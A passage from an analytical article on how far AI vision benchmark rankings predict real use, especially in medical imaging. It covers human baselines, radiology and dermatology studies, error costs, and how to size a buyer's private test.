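| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6 | Claude Opus 5.5, 44.6 | 9.0 | Yes | Gemini 4, GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| MarrBench | Autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, 65.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, 60.2 | 5.0 | No | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 |
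| VIALS-AA | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 64 | GPT-6 Astra, 63 | About 1 | No | GPT-6.2 |
| Multimodal Knowledge Agent | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 57 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | About 3 | Doubtful | GPT-6.2 |

Astra ranked first on two tests, neither of which included Gemini 4. On VIALS-AA and the Multimodal Knowledge Agent test, which did include Gemini 4 models, it ranked below Carbon. The obvious next step would be to test Carbon or Argon on Humanity's Sixth Sense, and Astra on MarrBench.

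### Why the leader differs

Some of the differences between the rankings arise because the tests covered different models. The last four tests in the table all included Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The two were level on MarrBench and two points apart on both Humanity's Sixth Sense and VIALS-AA. The gap was larger on the Multimodal Knowledge Agent test, though Sol was still within ten points of the leader. These two models compare similarly on very different tasks, and the changes in first place are mostly among models that some of the tests left out.

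Rankings also depend on the task, even among the same models. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* both tested Astra, Fable 5, Qwen, Muse Spark and Kimi. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Qwen was the most frequent runner-up to Astra, partly because it is good at locating objects. It came fourth of the five in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where that skill is little help with questions such as why someone has stopped running for a bus.

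A single label, such as "text recognition", can also cover several skills. Astra came first for text recognition in the September study, with 98.1, but ranked 11th of 58 on Roboflow's text-reading test, where it scored 77.8% at low reasoning effort. On that test it copied out text very well (95.9%) but was much worse at picking out a single value (60.9%) and at showing where text was on the page (75.5%). The lower reasoning setting may also have hurt its score. Someone digitising letters could reasonably choose a different model from someone extracting one total from each invoice.

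Finally, the marking method can change which model scores higher. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, tested an older generation of models on visual illusions and marked each answer twice, once with a fixed program and once with a judge model. On illusions of motion, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.9% with the program and 99.4% with the judge model, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 94.9% with both. The program had apparently failed to find many of Gemini's answers.

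## What a ranking says about use in practice

Suppose a dermatology clinic wants a model to sort photographs of skin lesions, sees GPT-6 Astra at the top of a vision ranking and buys access to it. The ranking supports that decision only if four premises hold:

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The score measures the skill in its name | No-image and wrong-image controls, and a check of the model's explanations |
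| The gap between the models is real | A paired comparison with a confidence interval |
| The skill carries over to the clinic's images | Results on images from the clinic, or on very similar ones |
| The gap outweighs differences in cost, speed and kinds of error | Prices, response times, and a count of each type of error with an estimate of the harm it does |

A tester can check whether a score measures vision, and whether a gap between scores is real, without knowing who will use the model. The other two premises depend on the buyer's images and costs, so a public ranking can't settle them. Medicine is a good field for testing the whole argument because a biopsy or later treatment often shows what the right answer was, and the models can be compared with specialists.

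### Right answers with faulty explanations

The *New England Journal of Medicine* runs an online quiz, the Image Challenge, in which readers see a medical image and choose one of five answers. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 207 of these questions to GPT-4V. They told it to reply in three sections, first describing the image, then recalling the relevant medical knowledge, then reasoning to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties answered the questions in their own fields. The physicians then marked each section of GPT-4V's replies against the journal's explanations.

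GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, and the physicians, working without references, answered 77.8%. GPT-4V alone was right on 36 questions and the physicians alone on 28. GPT-4V's lead was 3.9 points, with a margin of error of 7.6 points by the paired formula given earlier, so the study doesn't show that it was better.

GPT-4V's explanations were much worse than its answers. Of its 169 correct answers, 60 (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one section of the explanation. Across all 169, the image description was faulty in 27.2%, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one reply, GPT-4V described three CT images when there were only two. It gave both a correct answer and a flawless explanation on just 109 of the 207 questions (53%).

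Some of those flaws may have been trivial, because the physicians could mark a section "partially correct" for missing a minor detail. Two physicians who marked the same 34 cases agreed only moderately about the image descriptions. Nobody marked the physicians' own explanations, so we don't know whether GPT-4V's were worse than a doctor's. On the other hand, the physicians who did better on the quiz also found more flaws, so the others may have missed some. A model's written explanation also may not reflect how it reached its answer, but a flawed explanation will still mislead a doctor who uses it to check that answer.

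Newer models have a related problem. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took questions based on the same journal's cases and selected 175 that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them; random guessing would score 20%.

Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They see this as a sign that the models don't properly combine image and text. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored below 20%, so these two must have based their answers on the new image about half the time. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

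Some evidence suggests that explanations have improved along with accuracy. In 2023, images didn't help GPT-4V at all on Japan's medical licensing exam, according to *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*. Morton reports in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* that OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were far more accurate than earlier models on that exam, and that human raters also found their answers more legitimate.

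### What "better than humans" means

People's scores on the Image Challenge depend a lot on who takes the test. The 49% in this table comes from an earlier study of the quiz, described in *Advancing medical imaging with language models*.

| Who answered | Questions | People, % correct | GPT-4V, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 936, from 2005 to 2023 | 49 | 61 |
| A senior medical student, without references | 207, from 2020 to 2024 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
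| Nine physicians, without references | The same 207 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| The same physicians, with references | The same 207 | 95.2 | 81.6 |

GPT-4V beat the student by 20 points but lost by almost 14 to the physicians when they could look things up. It had no web access, so the comparison without references was more equal. But doctors can look things up at work, so the comparison with references is more relevant to a hospital.

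People with similar jobs also differ widely. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three readers answered the same 80 questions and scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3%. A model that scored 70% would do better than one of them and worse than the other two. A large dermatology study included 652 physicians and 1,117 cases, according to Practical Dermatology. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that accuracy rose with experience, reaching 74.2% among physicians with more than ten years of it, while the specialist model PanDerm scored 72.2%. PanDerm therefore did better than the less experienced doctors but not the most experienced.

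One of the weakest human baselines in common use comes from *MedXpertQA* (2025). In the September 2026 comparison by Rasheed and colleagues, Astra scored 86.0 on medical understanding and humans scored 45.5, while the weakest of the six models beat the humans by 28 points. The 45.5 matches the human score on MedXpertQA's image questions, which the benchmark labels "Expert (Pre-Licensed)". The people behind that score were senior medical students or trainees preparing for licensing exams. Their score comes from existing records of answers to the individual questions, not from a group that sat the finished test, so the people and the models did not work under matching conditions. Astra's 40-point lead therefore does not show that it reads scans better than a radiologist, and on pathology images it was far behind people. Even a comparison with radiologists proves little if the questions give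 away their answers, since the text-only model in the "Mirage" study also beat radiologists.

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. They gave 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans to four radiologists, four trainees and five models, and asked each for a single diagnosis, with no options to choose from. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45%, GPT-5 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. The cases were deliberately hard, so both GPT-5 and the radiologists would probably do better on a hospital's ordinary scans.

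Two months later, the team announced in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51% and overtaken the trainees. The lead is three cases out of 50, and the trainees' reported score of 45% is doubtful. The original paper gives their scores by type of scan as 57% for CT, 58% for MRI and 53% for X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, these average 56%, and the breakdown by part of the body gives 55%. The models' breakdowns by type of scan do match their totals. If the trainees scored about 55%, Gemini 3 Pro had not yet caught up with them.

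### From exam questions to other images

Two models that tie on an exam can differ on a simpler and more practical task. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Jev 1.14 both scored 0.79 on MedXpertQA's image questions. When naming abdominal organs in side-on scan slices, Luna scored 0.68 and Jev 0.80. Clef-flash, which had the lowest exam score of the four models at 0.64, also scored 0.80 on the organ task.

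The same study has results for 11 imaging tasks, such as judging the quality of a CT scan and finding pneumonia in children. Across all tasks and all pairs of models with different exam scores, the model with the higher exam score did better on the task in 28 of 47 comparisons (60%), excluding ties. Chance would give 50%. The 60% figure is rough because there are only four models, so the comparisons overlap heavily.

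A gain on one set of medical images may not extend to another set of the same kind. D'Cunha and colleagues compared general models with versions given extra medical training. All the medical versions did better than their general models on three older benchmarks. On similar images from the new benchmark, OctoMed again did better, MedGemma did about the same and the two Lingshu models did worse. One possible reason is that developers often train medical models on data closely related to the older benchmarks.

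### What broad rankings do predict

General rankings are still of some use. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the small open model Gemma-3-4B came last in all eight medical specialties, usually with about half the score of the leading models. GPT-5 at medium effort came first in five of the eight, including radiology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last of the leading models in radiology but first in ophthalmology. Its lead in ophthalmology could easily be luck, since there were only 60 eye cases.

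Rankings also tend to hold on new images that are similar to the old ones. D'Cunha and colleagues split their hardest questions into a public set and a larger private one. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were the top three models on both.

The scores that Rasheed and colleagues published allow a test across very different tasks. Their "scientific reasoning" score comes from college-exam questions, and nine of their other capabilities are closer to practical work, covering driving, robotics, medical scans, microscopy and satellite images. Here is how often the better model on the exam questions was also better on the practical ones, leaving out ties:

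| Pairs of models | Gap on the exam questions | Same model ahead on the practical task |
|---|---|---|
| Astra and one of the other five | At least 4.5 points | 43 of 45 comparisons (96%) |
| Two of the other five | At most 1.8 points | 50 of 80 comparisons (62%) |

The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is 0.49 for all six models and 0.25 without Astra. The exam questions predicted the clear leader well but not the order of the rest. A buyer can reasonably use a broad ranking to draw up a shortlist and ignore small differences between models.

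But even a clear lead can disappear on a particular job. Astra was almost 13 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which tests everyday inference from pictures. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) gave both models photographs of 200 biopsied skin lesions and asked them to choose among six diagnoses. Astra got 84 right and Fable 85. Lynch also trained a small image-recognition network, with a design from 2015, on 68,011 skin images, and it got 125 right. The clinic at the start of this section would have paid for a model that had no lead on its kind of image, and overlooked a more accurate tool that can run in a phone's browser.

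Doctors had chosen to biopsy every lesion in that test, so the harmless ones looked more suspicious than usual. The network had trained on images from the archive that released the test set, though not on the same lesions or patients. Astra and Fable ran at default settings, and more reasoning might have helped them.

### Costs and kinds of error

Astra and Fable made very different mistakes in Lynch's test:

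| Diagnosis | Number of lesions | Astra, correct | Fable 5.1, correct | Trained network, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (precancerous) | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (harmless) | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |

Astra recognised every basal cell carcinoma, partly because it gave that diagnosis for 75 of the 200 lesions. Those 75 included 14 of the 30 melanomas, which is a serious error, but a patient with either diagnosis needs treatment. The network, the most accurate of the three tools, named more melanomas correctly than Astra but mistook 14 for harmless growths, compared with at most eight for Astra. If the named diagnosis alone had decided who was treated, more melanoma patients would have been sent home using the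 network than using either of the other tools.

A single accuracy figure treats all these errors alike, and so does balanced accuracy, which averages the share of cancers caught and the share of harmless lesions cleared. In the dermatology study that McNulty describes, AI scored 0.82 on this measure, higher than the doctors. It cleared 94% to 97% of harmless lesions, which implies that it caught only about 70% of the cancers. The doctors accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers.

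The second version of RadLE, from 2026, has 200 cases and takes confidence into account. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. At ten points a case, a model that is always confident and gets 120 cases right and 80 wrong scores 400. A model that gets 100 right and 20 wrong and answers "I don't know" to the other 80 scores 800, even though it gets fewer cases right.

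Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, higher than any model. Claude Fable 5 came closest with 758, but Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand to a human. A hospital where a radiologist checks every reading might choose Gemini, but Fable or Muse Spark would be safer where nobody will check the confident answers.

Buyers can calculate the cost of each additional task solved by dividing the extra cost per task by the gain in accuracy. On VIALS-AA, the test of scientific images, Claude Opus 5.5 scored two points more than GPT-6.1 Sol and cost about $1.74 more per task. If that lead is real, each additional task solved costs $1.74 / 0.02, or about $87. A buyer might pay that to avoid a failure that ruins a week of laboratory work, but not one that someone can fix in five minutes. Slower settings need the same scrutiny,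 because Datta and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy on the first version of RadLE hardly changed with reasoning effort.

### Running a private test

A buyer can check all four premises with a test on its own images:

1. **Collect the images.** Draw them at random from recent work, including the blurred and badly lit ones, and use only one image per patient or document. If a rare case matters a lot, add more examples of it and report them separately. Keep the images off the internet and turn off data sharing, as Datta and colleagues did.
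2. **Write the answers in advance.** Use a biopsy, a payment record or some other firm evidence if there is any. Otherwise, have two people answer separately and settle their disagreements before they see any model's reply. Write down which errors would be serious, too.
3. **Get a human score.** Ask the people who do the job now to answer a sample of the same images, with their usual time and references. People who helped write the answers shouldn't take part.
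4. **Run two snapshots.** Test both candidates on the same days, with the prompt, image size and reasoning setting that the job will use. Keep every reply, with its cost and response time.
5. **Add controls.** Send about 100 of the questions again without the image, and again with an image from another case. This also shows what would happen if an upload failed. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed melanoma from skin photographs that didn't exist.
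6. **Compare in pairs.** Count the images that only one model got right, calculate the interval for its lead, and then compare the serious errors separately.

The number of images depends on how often the models differ. Let d be the share of images on which one model is right and the other wrong, and g the smallest lead worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of g at the usual 5% significance level, the buyer needs about

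n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

images, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², before rounding, and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. If the models differ on 20% of images and the buyer cares about a five-point lead, this gives 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620 images. The models would differ on about 124 of them, and the better one would be right on roughly 78 of those.

Detecting a ten-point lead would take only about 150 images, while a three-point lead would take about 1,740. For a five-point lead, the number falls to about 310 if the models differ on 10% of images and rises to about 930 if they differ on 30%. A pilot with 100 images gives a rough estimate of how often they differ (d). In Lynch's test, the counts by diagnosis show that Astra and Fable differed on at least 43 of the 200 lesions, so the test could reliably detect only a lead of about nine points or more.

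One person needs about 21 hours to write answers for 620 images, at two minutes each. A small clinic that can test only 150 images would miss a true five-point lead about seven times in ten. If no model clearly wins, the clinic should choose by price and by the serious errors it finds in the replies.
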